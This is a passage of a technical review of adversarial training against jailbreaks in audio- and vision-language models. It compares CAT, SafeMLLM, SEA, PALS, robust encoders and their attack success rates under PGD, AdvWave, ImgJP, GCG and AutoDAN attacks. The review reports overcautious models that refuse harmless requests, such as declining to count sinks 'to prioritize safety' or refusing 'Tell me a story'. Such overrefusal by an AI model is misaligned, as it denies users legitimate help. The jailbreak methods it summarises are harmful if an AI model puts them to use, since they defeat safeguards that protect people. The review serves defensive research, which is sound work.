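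It is less clear why benign questions should make a model more robust, because the experiment changed several things at once. A benign epoch covers the whole benign set, so a larger set also means more training between adversarial epochs. The model trains on about 4 benign recordings for each harmful one when the benign set is 25 hours long, and about 24 when it is 150 hours long.

The benign set may also contain refusals. It draws on two text collections, Alpaca and MOSS, and matches SpeechGuard's training set in number of examples and hours. Peri and colleagues describe the MOSS part of that set as safety-aligned instructions. If Alexos and colleagues used the same recordings, adding "benign" data also added training on safe answers, and even the models with no separate safety stage had some safety training.

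### How far to trust the result

Adversarial training probably helped, but 66 requests are too few to estimate its benefit over safety fine-tuning precisely. For the large model, the gap is 22.7 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 6 to 39 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 66 test questions were new to the model or only the recordings of them were. Each question could have recordings in many voices, so if the team set aside individual recordings for testing, the model might have trained on the same question in another voice.

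A language model judged whether answers were safe. Compared with human labels on 100 answers, it caught 65% of the unsafe ones. It flagged 19 of 66 answers from the adversarially trained large model as unsafe. If it caught 65% there too, the true number would be about 29, and the safety rate 56%. But the same correction would raise the count for the large model with no safety stage from 58 to 89, which is impossible with only 66 requests. The judge must catch a different share of unsafe answers from different models, or sometimes flag safe ones.

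Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the same judge evaluated every model. That holds only if the judge detects each model's unsafe answers equally well. To erase the large model's advantage, the judge would have to detect all of the safety-tuned model's unsafe answers but only 56% of the adversarially trained model's. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could reduce the advantage.

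An off-topic answer can also count as safe. About 9 of the adversarially trained model's 66 answers were irrelevant, so some of its 47 safe answers may not be refusals. The safety-tuned model gave about 11 irrelevant answers, so off-topic answers don't explain the difference between the two models.

The test attack was also no stronger than the one used in training. For the large model, both used 50 steps of the same size. Alexos and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 100 steps, and safety rates fell further before levelling off for most models. The 71.2% is therefore not the worst case even for this attack, and the team didn't try others, such as appending optimised sound to the request.

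The attack succeeded on about 19 requests in 66, and in those cases adversarial training barely slowed it compared with safety tuning. Successful attacks took an average of 19 steps on the adversarially trained large model, 17 on the safety-tuned one and 8 on the one with no safety stage. These averages leave out the requests that withstood all 50 steps, so they understate the attacker's total effort.

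The comparison with safety fine-tuning may not isolate the effect of the perturbations. The text describes safety fine-tuning on the harmful recordings alone, but the results table also lists 150 hours of benign speech for it. If that entry refers only to the earlier question-answering stage, the adversarially trained model differed in two ways, the perturbations and the continued benign training, and either could have helped. A cleaner baseline would alternate harmful and benign epochs in the same way, but without the perturbations.

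Alexos and colleagues also did not report how the trained models handle harmless requests. They included benign epochs to keep the model helpful, but measured safety and relevance only on harmful questions. A model that refused nearly everything would score well on both measures if the judge counted refusals as relevant, as SpeechGuard's judge was told to do.

Every adversarially trained model used the same recipe, which is the biggest gap for the question of placement. No version trained only the encoder or only the adapter, so the results can't show whether LoRA in the backbone was necessary or whether another placement would have done better. The backbone, FLAN-T5, is also unusual by current standards. Peri and colleagues chose it knowing that its developers hadn't explicitly trained it to be safe, so the model had to learn refusals that most recent audio-language models inherit from their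 backbones.

### Successors on Qwen2-Audio

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment, on a Qwen model or any other, and Feng and colleagues did not include it in their tests of defences. Much of the other work changes the model's internal representations or filters its input. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) groups current jailbreak defences into these two approaches.

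The nearest successor is *Rebellion* (November 2025), which trained Qwen2-Audio to reason its way to a refusal. Its training also includes an inner attack, but this attack shifts the model's hidden representations instead of perturbing the recording. It finds the shift in a single gradient step, whereas Alexos and colleagues needed 30 or 50 steps through the whole model.

The test used AdvWave, a white-box attack that adds optimised sound to the end of the request. With three seconds of added sound, the original Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 90% of requests. The rate was 26.25% after ordinary reasoning training that included safety examples, and 1.25% after Rebellion. Rebellion also cut harmful answers to reworded requests from 50.56% to zero, while accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 36.3%.

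Rebellion was much less effective against longer attacks. With about six seconds of added sound, the harmful share after Rebellion was 8.75%, but it rose to 28.75% with about nine seconds and 32.5% with twelve. After ordinary reasoning training, it was 85% to 90% at these lengths. Rebellion therefore kept a large advantage, but its result at the default attack length gave little idea of how often a stronger attack would succeed. The same could be true of the 71.2% that Alexos and colleagues report.

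*SARSteer*, which defends a model by steering activations toward refusal without retraining, also includes a waveform PGD test on Qwen2-Audio. With perturbed audio, the defence reduced harmful answers from 24.4% to 6.0%. But the undefended model gave harmful answers to 51.6% of the same kind of requests when the audio was clean, so the perturbation made the requests less effective, apparently by making the speech harder to understand. Random noise had much the same effect. The test therefore provides little evidence about resistance to a working gradient-based jailbreak, and it can't replace repeating the FLAN-T5 experiment on a Qwen model.

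## Training the backbone against perturbed embeddings

Alexos and colleagues computed their perturbations through the whole speech model, although training probably changed only the backbone and perhaps the adapter. If the encoder stays frozen, the inner attack can skip it and perturb the backbone's input vectors directly. Researchers developed this shortcut for text models and then tried it on models that take images, where training with it stopped nearly all gradient-based jailbreaks in their tests.

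As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a backbone against gradient-based perturbations of its audio embeddings. The nearest case is *Rebellion*, whose inner attack shifts hidden representations inside Qwen2-Audio.

### Which attacks the shortcut covers

Let $e=A_\psi(E_\phi(x))$ be the audio embeddings of a clean recording. Embedding-level adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\eta\in B}-\log P_\theta(y\mid e+\eta)\Big],$$

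where $B$ is the set of shifts that the inner attack may use, such as all shifts that move each vector by at most $r$.

A perturbation $\delta$ of the waveform also reaches the backbone as a shift of the embeddings:

$$\eta(\delta)=A_\psi(E_\phi(x+\delta))-A_\psi(E_\phi(x)).$$

If $B$ contains every shift an attacker can cause in this way, the worst loss over waveform perturbations cannot exceed the worst loss over $B$. A backbone that refuses under every shift in $B$ would then refuse under every waveform perturbation within the attacker's limit, however fragile the encoder is.

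$B$ is hard to choose. Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates, and waveform perturbations could shift one by up to 3 and the other by up to 0.1. A circle with a radius just over 3 would cover all of these shifts, but about 96% of its area would be shifts that no waveform perturbation could cause. A circle of radius 1 would miss most of the possible shifts in the first coordinate, and would still include shifts in the second that are ten times larger than any perturbation could cause.

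A developer can't solve this just by making $B$ very large. If $B$ includes the embeddings of a harmless request, training pushes the backbone to refuse an input it should answer. Even with a smaller $B$, the backbone may lose some of its ordinary ability while becoming resistant to attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Where the method comes from

Text models have a similar mismatch, because an attacker can enter only tokens, while training can move the tokens' embeddings anywhere. R2D2, an early adversarial training method, avoids the mismatch by using the GCG attack to search for a suffix of actual tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each R2D2 training example. Their own method, CAT, perturbs the embeddings directly and needs 10 forward and 10 backward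 passes.

CAT's inner attack makes a harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely. Training then lowers

$$-\log P_\theta(y\mid e+\eta)+\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid e+\eta),$$

where $y$ is a refusal, along with an ordinary loss on harmless conversations. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under the same perturbation. CAT trains LoRA matrices in all of the backbone's linear layers.

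CAT never trains on attack text, but it made five text models more robust on average to three attacks that write text. PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the request, succeeded against Zephyr-7B 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. The model trained with R2D2 also refused the request "Tell me a story". Xhonneux and colleagues tested a variant of CAT and found that the same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gain seems to come from the perturbations.

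Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer some theory for why this works. They studied a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems and proved an upper bound on its error under input attacks. The bound falls as the training perturbations get larger. It also depends on how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and is best when no direction is stretched very much or very little. In an audio-language model, a deep encoder and an adapter do this stretching rather than an embedding matrix, so the result is only suggestive there.

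The main weakness is that small perturbations stay close to the requests in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They used a different kind of language model to write 1,600 varied harmful prompts, then ran CAT's attack around each one, limiting the number of steps but not the size of the perturbation. *MixAT* (2025) instead combines perturbed embeddings with attacks made of real tokens, because it found that using either alone limits how well the defence generalises.

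The choice of harmful answer can also narrow the training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that an attack aimed at one fixed answer keeps producing similar failures. Their inner attack learns several shifts of an early layer at once, and favours those that have large and different effects on a later layer. For speech, a similarly varied training set would include different wordings, voices and accents, which a small region around one recording is unlikely to cover.

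CAT's perturbation limits would probably be too small for audio. They range from 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding. In the attacks on Whisper by Zhang and colleagues, the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features at the last layer was 0.85. If the vectors kept their length, that corresponds to a shift of

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.85)}\approx0.55,$$

or 55% of the vector's length. This is a rough comparison, since the adapter could shrink or enlarge the shift and those attacks aimed to disrupt transcription. A developer should instead run waveform attacks on the actual model and measure how far the embeddings move.

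### SafeMLLM's learned blocks

SafeMLLM applies embedding-level training to vision-language models. It adds two blocks of eight learned vectors to a written harmful request, rather than shifting the embeddings of a real image. The block before the request stands in for an adversarial image, and the block after it stands in for an adversarial suffix. Both start as the embeddings of random words, and the attack then adjusts them freely, so they need not match any word or image.

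For each harmful request, GPT-4 Turbo writes the opening of a compliant answer, $c$, and a refusal, $r$. The inner attack minimises the following loss, summed over four requests that share the same two blocks:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log p(c)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(c)-\log p(r)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of a response given the request and the blocks, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The $-\log p(c)$ term makes the compliant opening likely, and the contrastive term makes it more likely than the refusal. If $\log p(c)$ is −5 and $\log p(r)$ is −3, the contrastive loss before weighting is about 2.1. It falls to about 0.1 if the attack raises $\log p(c)$ to −1 and $\log p(r)$ stays the same. According to *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, an attack that only lowered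 the probability of the refusal could make the model produce nonsense, which would be a poor example to train on.

After 40 attack steps, training holds the blocks fixed and updates the model on the same loss with $c$ and $r$ swapped, to make the refusal likely. It adds a utility loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer on harmless questions about images. The procedure takes 250 updates and uses 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless image-question pairs.

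SafeMLLM trains LoRA matrices in both the adapter and the backbone and keeps the image encoder frozen. However, the learned blocks enter after the adapter and the harmful examples contain no image, so the defence loss sends no gradient to the adapter. The adapter learns only from the harmless examples, so almost all of the robustness training must take place in the backbone.

### What the comparison says about training the backbone alone

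The same paper tests six vision-language models, with language backbones of 7 or 13 billion parameters. It compares SafeMLLM with R2D2 and CAT, which train the language backbone before it is connected to the adapter and encoder. The main image attack, ImgJP, has full access to the defended model and optimises one image on 25 harmful requests, with no limit on how much the image can change. The paper then tests that image on 100 new requests.

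| Average attack success over six models | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (optimised image) | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA (another optimised image) | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG (optimised text suffix) | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (rewritten text) | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep (harmful text in an image) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |

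The R2D2 and CAT results are good evidence that a backbone can learn some resistance to image perturbations even when its adversarial training includes no images. On the two LLaVA models, CAT lowered ImgJP's average success from 67% to 6.5%, while ordinary safety fine-tuning with VLGuard lowered it only to 62%.

But the protection from text-only training is uneven. After CAT, ImgJP succeeded 4% of the time on LLaVA-13B and 50% on MiniGPT-v4-13B. Perturbed images probably move some backbones' inputs outside the region that CAT covered. Another possible cause is that CAT changed the backbone after its adapter had learned to work with the original version, and neither was then adjusted to fit the other.

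CAT and SafeMLLM differ in where they place the perturbation, how far it can move, the loss and the training data, so the gap between CAT's 19.8% and SafeMLLM's 1.5% doesn't isolate the effect of training the adapter. Removing parts of SafeMLLM gives a better idea of what matters.

| ImgJP success on the 13B models | MiniGPT-v4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 50% | 24% | 4% |
| SafeMLLM without the block before the request | 5% | 23% | 1% |
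| SafeMLLM without the block after the request | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| SafeMLLM without the contrastive terms | 23% | 18% | 0% |
| Full SafeMLLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The block that stands in for an image accounts for nearly all of the advantage over CAT for InstructBLIP, while the contrastive terms matter more for MiniGPT-v4. So perturbing the place where the other modality enters helps, but the attack strength and the training loss can matter just as much.

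The most useful test of this shortcut replaces the front block with a real image and runs the inner attack through the image encoder. After this training, ImgJP succeeded on 5% of requests for LLaVA-7B and none for LLaVA-13B, compared with 6% and none after training with the learned blocks. Another version, which perturbed the image and text representations at five depths in the backbone, was slightly less robust, with attack success rates of 10% and 3%. Leaving out the encoder therefore saved compute with no clear loss of robustness. However, LLaVA is an easy test, since removing any single part of SafeMLLM barely changed its results. The same comparison on InstructBLIP would be more informative.

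These image attacks may also understate what an attacker could do. ImgJP ran for only 100 iterations, though VAA ran for 5,000 and still almost always failed. Both attacks reuse one image across many requests, and an image optimised for a single request might work better.

### How the utility loss prevents blanket refusal

To measure the effect of SafeMLLM's utility loss, GPT-4 Turbo scored models' answers to 100 harmless image questions on a ten-point scale. Removing the loss from training lowered InstructBLIP-13B's score from 7.34 to 1.97 and MiniGPT-v4-13B's from 6.81 to 2.10. One model trained without the loss declined to count the sinks in a bathroom, saying it had to "prioritize safety".

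LLaVA-13B's score fell only from 7.45 to 7.29. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* notes that LLaVA's backbone had prior safety training, which may have reduced how much it needed to change. On MM-Vet, a broader test of image understanding, all six models trained with the utility loss improved or stayed within a point of their original scores. Ordinary questions like these don't test whether a model has begun refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

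### Moving the method to audio

The paper warns that SafeMLLM may be ineffective against attacks through audio. In SafeMLLM's training, the harmful request is always clean text between two blocks of learned vectors. In a spoken jailbreak, the perturbation can alter the vectors that carry the request itself. An audio version would therefore need to perturb those vectors, as CAT does. It might also use learned blocks to represent sounds that an attacker adds before or after the speech.

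The length of the blocks would need testing too. Eight learned vectors stood in for the 576 that LLaVA-13B uses to represent an image. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier theory and experiments in which training on short adversarial suffixes protected text models against quadratically longer ones. On MiniGPT-v4-13B, the defence improved as the blocks grew from 2 vectors to 32, but got worse at 64. Three seconds of added sound in Qwen2-Audio would occupy about 75 vectors.

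Few audio defences train the model. Feng and colleagues list three in their survey: Alexos and colleagues' experiment, a method that reshapes the model's representations, and SEA, which trains on synthetic embeddings.

### SEA's synthetic embeddings

In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) wanted to give a model safety training for audio without collecting harmful recordings. They started with the encoder's output for silence and adjusted it by gradient descent, with the whole model frozen, until the model described it as containing a chosen harmful activity or product. For Qwen2-Audio, this took an average of 12 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card and succeeded 98% of the time. The model interprets the adjusted output as harmful content, even if no recording could produce it.

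Lu and colleagues then pair each synthetic embedding with a safe response and a written instruction that refers to the embedding. During safety training, they feed the embedding in after the encoder, so only the later parts of the model can learn from it. They try supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on safe answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one while limiting how far it moves from the original model. For comparison, they also run both methods on text alone.

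| Training for Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answers, written request | Harmful answers, spoken request | Harmful answers, key phrase spoken | Average, including a test with noise | Speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 7.7% | 24.1% | 20.2% | 5.47 |
| SFT on text | 5.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 11.9% | 5.58 |
| SFT with SEA | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.87 |
| DPO on text | 6.6% | 4.9% | 18.9% | 16.4% | 5.58 |
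| DPO with SEA | 7.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 5.57 |

Text-only training helped little when the written instruction looked harmless and the dangerous phrase was in the audio. Training on synthetic embeddings fixed most of this problem, so what a model learns from artificial vectors can transfer to real speech. With DPO, this training fixed most of the problem without lowering the speech score.

However, SEA is closer to safety fine-tuning than to adversarial training. It optimises embeddings to convey harmful content clearly, whereas a jailbreak optimises them to stop the model from refusing. The embeddings also stay fixed while the model trains, so they don't adapt to its new weaknesses. The remaining test uses three seconds of ordinary white noise, and Lu and colleagues did not test gradient-based perturbations. SEA could supply varied harmful examples for CAT's attack to perturb, but nobody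 appears to have tried this.

### Random noise in a full-duplex speech model

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) trains a full-duplex speech model, which listens and speaks at the same time, to tolerate noise in the vectors between its encoder and its language model. The encoder produces 12.5 vectors per second, and a quantiser rounds them to entries in eight codebooks. The training method, PALS, adds random noise just before the rounding, with more noise in directions where speech normally varies around a codebook entry. It also adds noise to the waveform, shaped to follow the level below which the speech would hide other sounds.

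The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{post}}+4\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid\hat z)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde z)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{post}}$ is the ordinary loss on conversations, $\hat z$ the clean tokens and $\tilde z$ the noisy ones. The KL term measures how much the noise changes the model's predicted response. PALS has no inner attack, so it isn't adversarial training. The loss updates the dialogue model's weights, but the paper also describes the waveform noise as a way to train the encoder, which leaves it unclear whether the encoder stayed fixed.

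The jailbreak test put an optimised three-second sound before harmful spoken requests. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on the undefended model and 9.1% after PALS. On a comparison model trained adversarially with ten-step PGD, the attack succeeded 15.8% of the time. Like the FLAN-T5 experiment, this result suggests that adversarial training can help a speech model resist jailbreaks. The paper gives too little detail about the comparison model to tell which weights the training updated or where it applied the perturbations.

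Training with random noise surprisingly beat training against an actual attack, but the rounding step is a reason to treat this result with caution. To compute a gradient through that step, the attacker used a standard approximation that treats rounding as if it changed nothing. If the approximation works poorly on the PALS model, the test would miss successful attacks. A gradient-free attack would be a useful check, but none is listed.

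Adding noise only to the vectors was also less effective than full PALS, which adds noise to the waveform too. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested this with a different attack, which forces a response that the attacker has chosen. The attack succeeded 8.3% of the time after full PALS and 14.9% of the time after PALS without the waveform noise. When the noise in the vectors was equally strong in every direction, the attack's success rate was 13.6%. Both results fit the concern that a simple region around the clean vectors matches real sounds poorly.

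A separate version of PALS offers a guarantee by running the model on 1,000 noisy copies of the input and taking the most common type of response. Any perturbation that moves the vectors by less than a calculated radius cannot change that type. The radius is at most 0.616, which Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate covers waveform perturbations at least 26 decibels below the level at which they would become audible over the speech. The quietest attacks they tested were 20 decibels below that level, so the guarantee covers none of them.

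## Starting from a robust encoder and then training the rest

FARE's drop-in encoders have to imitate the encoder they replace, and SafeMLLM leaves an ordinary encoder in place. A developer who can retrain the adapter and backbone can instead start with an encoder that is already robust and fit the rest of the model to it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) compares these approaches. Its experiments use images, not sound, but they appear to be the most controlled comparison so far of where to apply adversarial training.

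Most of the robustness came from the encoder. Adversarial training of the adapter and backbone helped a little when the encoder was robust but did harm when it wasn't. The harm is surprising because SafeMLLM stopped nearly all image jailbreaks even though it used an ordinary encoder.

### A quick test for choosing the encoder

Malik and colleagues chose among public image encoders that others had already adversarially trained. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G were first trained to match perturbed web images with their captions, as CLIP does with clean images, and then to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures. Four others were adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Building a LLaVA model around every encoder would take a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues first ran a test that needed less.

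The test fits a linear map $W$ from the robust encoder's features, $E_r(x)$, to CLIP's features, $E_c(x)$, by minimising

$$1-\cos\big(E_c(x),\,W E_r(x)\big).$$

Both encoders stay frozen. CLIP can classify an image by comparing the image's features with the text features of each class name, and a good map into CLIP's feature space lets the robust encoder do the same. A ten-step PGD attack then changes each pixel by up to 1/255 to weaken the match with the correct class name. If the encoder still classifies well, its mapped features align with CLIP's text features even under attack.

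The AdvXL encoders did well on this test, much better than the ImageNet-only encoders. The ranking was the same inside LLaVA, where AdvXL-G scored 34.4 on captioning under the strongest attack and ViT-B/16, an ImageNet-only encoder, scored 7.3. But ViT-B/16 was the only encoder of its group tested in LLaVA, and it is smaller than CLIP's encoder. The published test results also leave out AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which skipped the ImageNet step and were the best encoders. The test looks useful for avoiding wasted training runs, but it needs more checking.

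### How much each part contributed

LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages, with the encoder frozen in both. The alignment stage trains only the adapter, on captioned images. The instruction stage trains the adapter and, with LoRA, the backbone on questions and answers about images.

In the adversarial version of the instruction stage, three PGD steps change each image by up to 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely. The adapter and backbone then learn to give the correct answer despite the perturbation, whereas the jailbreak defences teach the model to refuse.

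For the strongest test, Malik and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size, and allowed changes of up to 8/255. They attacked each image using several correct captions or answers, then attacked the hardest cases again at higher numerical precision. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, and the attacks used 500 images from each. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

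| Encoder and training | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE as a drop-in encoder | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary training of adapter and backbone | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of adapter and backbone | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

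AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and design as CLIP's encoder, so a bigger encoder doesn't explain the gain. It also reduced clean performance less than FARE did.

Adversarial training of the other parts raised the captioning score under attack by only 1.9 points. Training with one PGD step instead of three gave a score of 42.1, and five steps gave 42.7, so the 1.9-point gain isn't much larger than the effect of changing the number of steps. The 4.3-point gain in question-answering accuracy is more convincing because accuracy rose on all four datasets.

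Two further experiments suggest that the encoder largely determines how vulnerable the model is. Perturbations computed on the model with ordinary CLIP barely affected the one with AdvXL-G, although both had the same language backbone. Malik and colleagues also built models with two encoders. Under a simpler attack, LLaVA scored 75.6 on one captioning dataset with AdvXL-G alone, 8.4 with ordinary CLIP alone, and 10.9 with both. An audio-language model with two paths from sound to backbone, such as DeSTA2.5-Audio, would probably need protection on both.

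### The ceiling on drop-in encoders

Malik and colleagues argue that having to stay close to CLIP's original features limits how well drop-in encoders can do. Sim-CLIP, another drop-in encoder, did about as well as FARE, scoring 11.2 on captioning and 13.1% on question answering under the strongest attack.

FARE seems to have done worse because of its encoder, rather than because the adapter and backbone never adapted to it. In a control in the paper's appendix, fully retraining the backbone with FARE's encoder raised average clean captioning from 87.6 to 92.7, but captioning under attack rose only from 13.0 to 13.6. Accuracy on attacked questions fell slightly, from 14.2% to 13.2%. Retraining helped the model use FARE's features without making it more robust.

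The comparison doesn't establish that imitation causes the limit, because the encoders' training data also differed. FARE made two passes over ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L had adversarial training on web-scale images and captions. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the narrow training data matters. On ImageNet-A, a variant of ImageNet, clean accuracy was 70.8% for an ordinary CLIP encoder and 23.7% for FARE trained at 4/255. TeCoA, which doesn't have to match CLIP's image features, was even lower, at 19.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief training on ImageNet makes both methods overfit.

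So the measured ceiling may apply only to FARE trained briefly on ImageNet, not to all drop-in encoders. Training with FARE's loss on data as large and varied as AdvXLCLIP-L's would test this. If robustness stayed low, that would be much stronger evidence that the need to imitate CLIP is the problem. For audio, this suggests training a drop-in encoder on varied speech before giving up on the approach.

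### Where adversarial training did harm

When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained the adapter and backbone behind an ordinary CLIP encoder, the average captioning score on clean inputs fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy on clean inputs fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, performance stayed at about zero. Even under a single Auto-PGD attack at 4/255, the trained model scored 3.3 on captioning, compared with 9.6 for the undefended one. Using adversarial training in the alignment stage as well did not make the model robust.

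A measurement at the adapter's output helps explain the failure. With ordinary CLIP, the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed image features was 0.53. Assuming the attack didn't change the length of the feature vectors, it moved them by about 97% of that length. For the adversarially trained model with a robust encoder, the similarity was about 0.95, or a movement of about 32% under the same assumption. A backbone behind ordinary CLIP therefore has to describe an image from features that the attack has heavily changed.

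The other harmful choice was to update the robust encoder along with the adapter and backbone. This lowered the captioning score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1 and question accuracy from 30.2% to 28.3%. The captioning score was even below the 41.6 the model reached with no adversarial training after pretraining. Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder should stay frozen during training at this stage, presumably because a short run on instruction data erases some of what it learned in large-scale pretraining.

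A part that is already robust can lose that robustness during joint training, which weakens the argument that training the whole model is best because every part can contribute.

### A similar result from Double Visual Defense

Wang and colleagues had followed much the same order in January 2025. They began by training an image encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from scratch on web images and captions. For a batch of perturbed images $x_i+\delta_i$ with captions $y_i$, one half of the contrastive loss for image $i$ is

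$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(x_i+\delta_i),T(y_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(E(x_i+\delta_i),T(y_j))/\tau\big)},$$

where $T$ is a frozen text encoder and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches. The other half compares each caption with all the images. The attack makes the wrong captions fit better, and training makes the right caption win again.

Suppose there are two captions, $\tau$ is 0.05, and the image's cosine similarities are 0.30 with the right caption and 0.20 with the wrong one. The right caption gets a probability of 88%. A perturbation that moves both similarities to 0.25 lowers that probability to 50%. Because the loss compares images with captions, the encoder learns to keep the features that connect an image to language stable.

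Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA with this encoder, both with and without perturbed images in the instruction stage. These are their results on the captioning dataset COCO and the question-answering dataset VQAv2.

| Encoder and instruction training | COCO, clean | COCO at 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, ordinary training | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0% |
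| FARE as a drop-in encoder | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary training | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial training at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 52.4% |

Most of the gain again came from the encoder, and adversarial training of the assembled model helped more with questions than with captions. The same training starting from ordinary CLIP produced what Wang and colleagues call "a completely crashed model".

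This supports Malik and colleagues' findings, but the studies aren't fully independent. Zeyu Wang, first author on *Double Visual Defense*, also led the earlier work behind the AdvXL encoders. ΔCLIP is also larger than the CLIP encoder that FARE started from, so size may explain part of its advantage.

The studies differ on whether to freeze the encoder. Wang and colleagues kept updating their encoder during adversarial instruction training, at one twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model, and robustness still improved. A low learning rate may be enough to prevent the damage that Malik and colleagues saw. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a frozen encoder, so freezing might have worked even better.

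The instruction stage helps more against attacks that force the model to output an exact sentence. At 16/255, these attacks succeeded 65% of the time with FARE, 20% after adversarial instruction training at 4/255 and 3.3% after training at 8/255. Wang and colleagues found that some perturbations against their robust models contained partial images of the target text, apparently because the attacker was starting to write the sentence into the picture. If the same happened with a robust audio encoder, an attacker might have to add sounds that resemble spoken words, which would be easier to notice.

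### The jailbreak results

Neither group trained its models to refuse harmful requests, but Malik and colleagues ran a white-box jailbreak test. The attack, VisualAdv, optimises an image to make the model more likely to produce toxic text. They paired these images with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw toxic responses, and counted the toxic responses with an automatic classifier.

| Perturbation limit | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction training |
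|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 261 |

The robust encoder cut toxic responses by about half or more at every perturbation limit. Adversarially training the adapter and backbone removed only 10 to 21 more toxic responses, which is too few to be confident about, although the direction was the same each time. FARE did nearly as well as AdvXLCLIP-L at the two smaller limits but gave no protection at 128/255. The ceiling seen clearly in captioning therefore mattered much less for weaker jailbreaks.

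These counts differ from the usual attack success rates because the classifier detects toxic language and might miss polite instructions for making a weapon. The table also has no row for unperturbed images, so the attack may not have caused some of the remaining toxic responses. Ordinary CLIP produced more toxic responses at 16/255 than at 128/255, even though the higher limit allows every perturbation that the lower one does, so the attack evidently didn't find the best perturbation every time.

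*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports the same kind of test at 128/255, with 137 toxic outputs for one robust encoder and 272 for another. All six counts for the second encoder also appear in Malik and colleagues' results for AdvXLCLIP-L at 64/255. This match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one set of results may be mislabelled. The broad reduction appears at all three limits, but the individual counts need checking.

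### Why did SafeMLLM succeed with an ordinary encoder?

SafeMLLM succeeded with the same placement of adversarial training that failed for Malik and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that refusing a written request is easier than describing an attacked image.

Suppose the encoder turns an image into one number, 0 for a cat and 10 for a dog, and an attacker can move that number by up to 6. The cat's number can then range from −6 to 6 and the dog's from 4 to 16. A 5 could come from either animal, and training the backbone more won't fix that. If a robust encoder limited the movement to 2, the ranges wouldn't overlap and the backbone could learn to separate them.

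If the image comes with a written request for bomb-making instructions, the right response is a refusal whether the number is −6, 5 or 16. The backbone can learn to refuse whatever the image is, because the harmful request is in the text.

This would also explain the drop in clean captioning. If many training images have lost the features that identify their contents, the model can reduce its loss by relying less on the image and giving generic captions. SafeMLLM avoids this because its harmless training examples use clean images.

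Other differences between the experiments could matter too.

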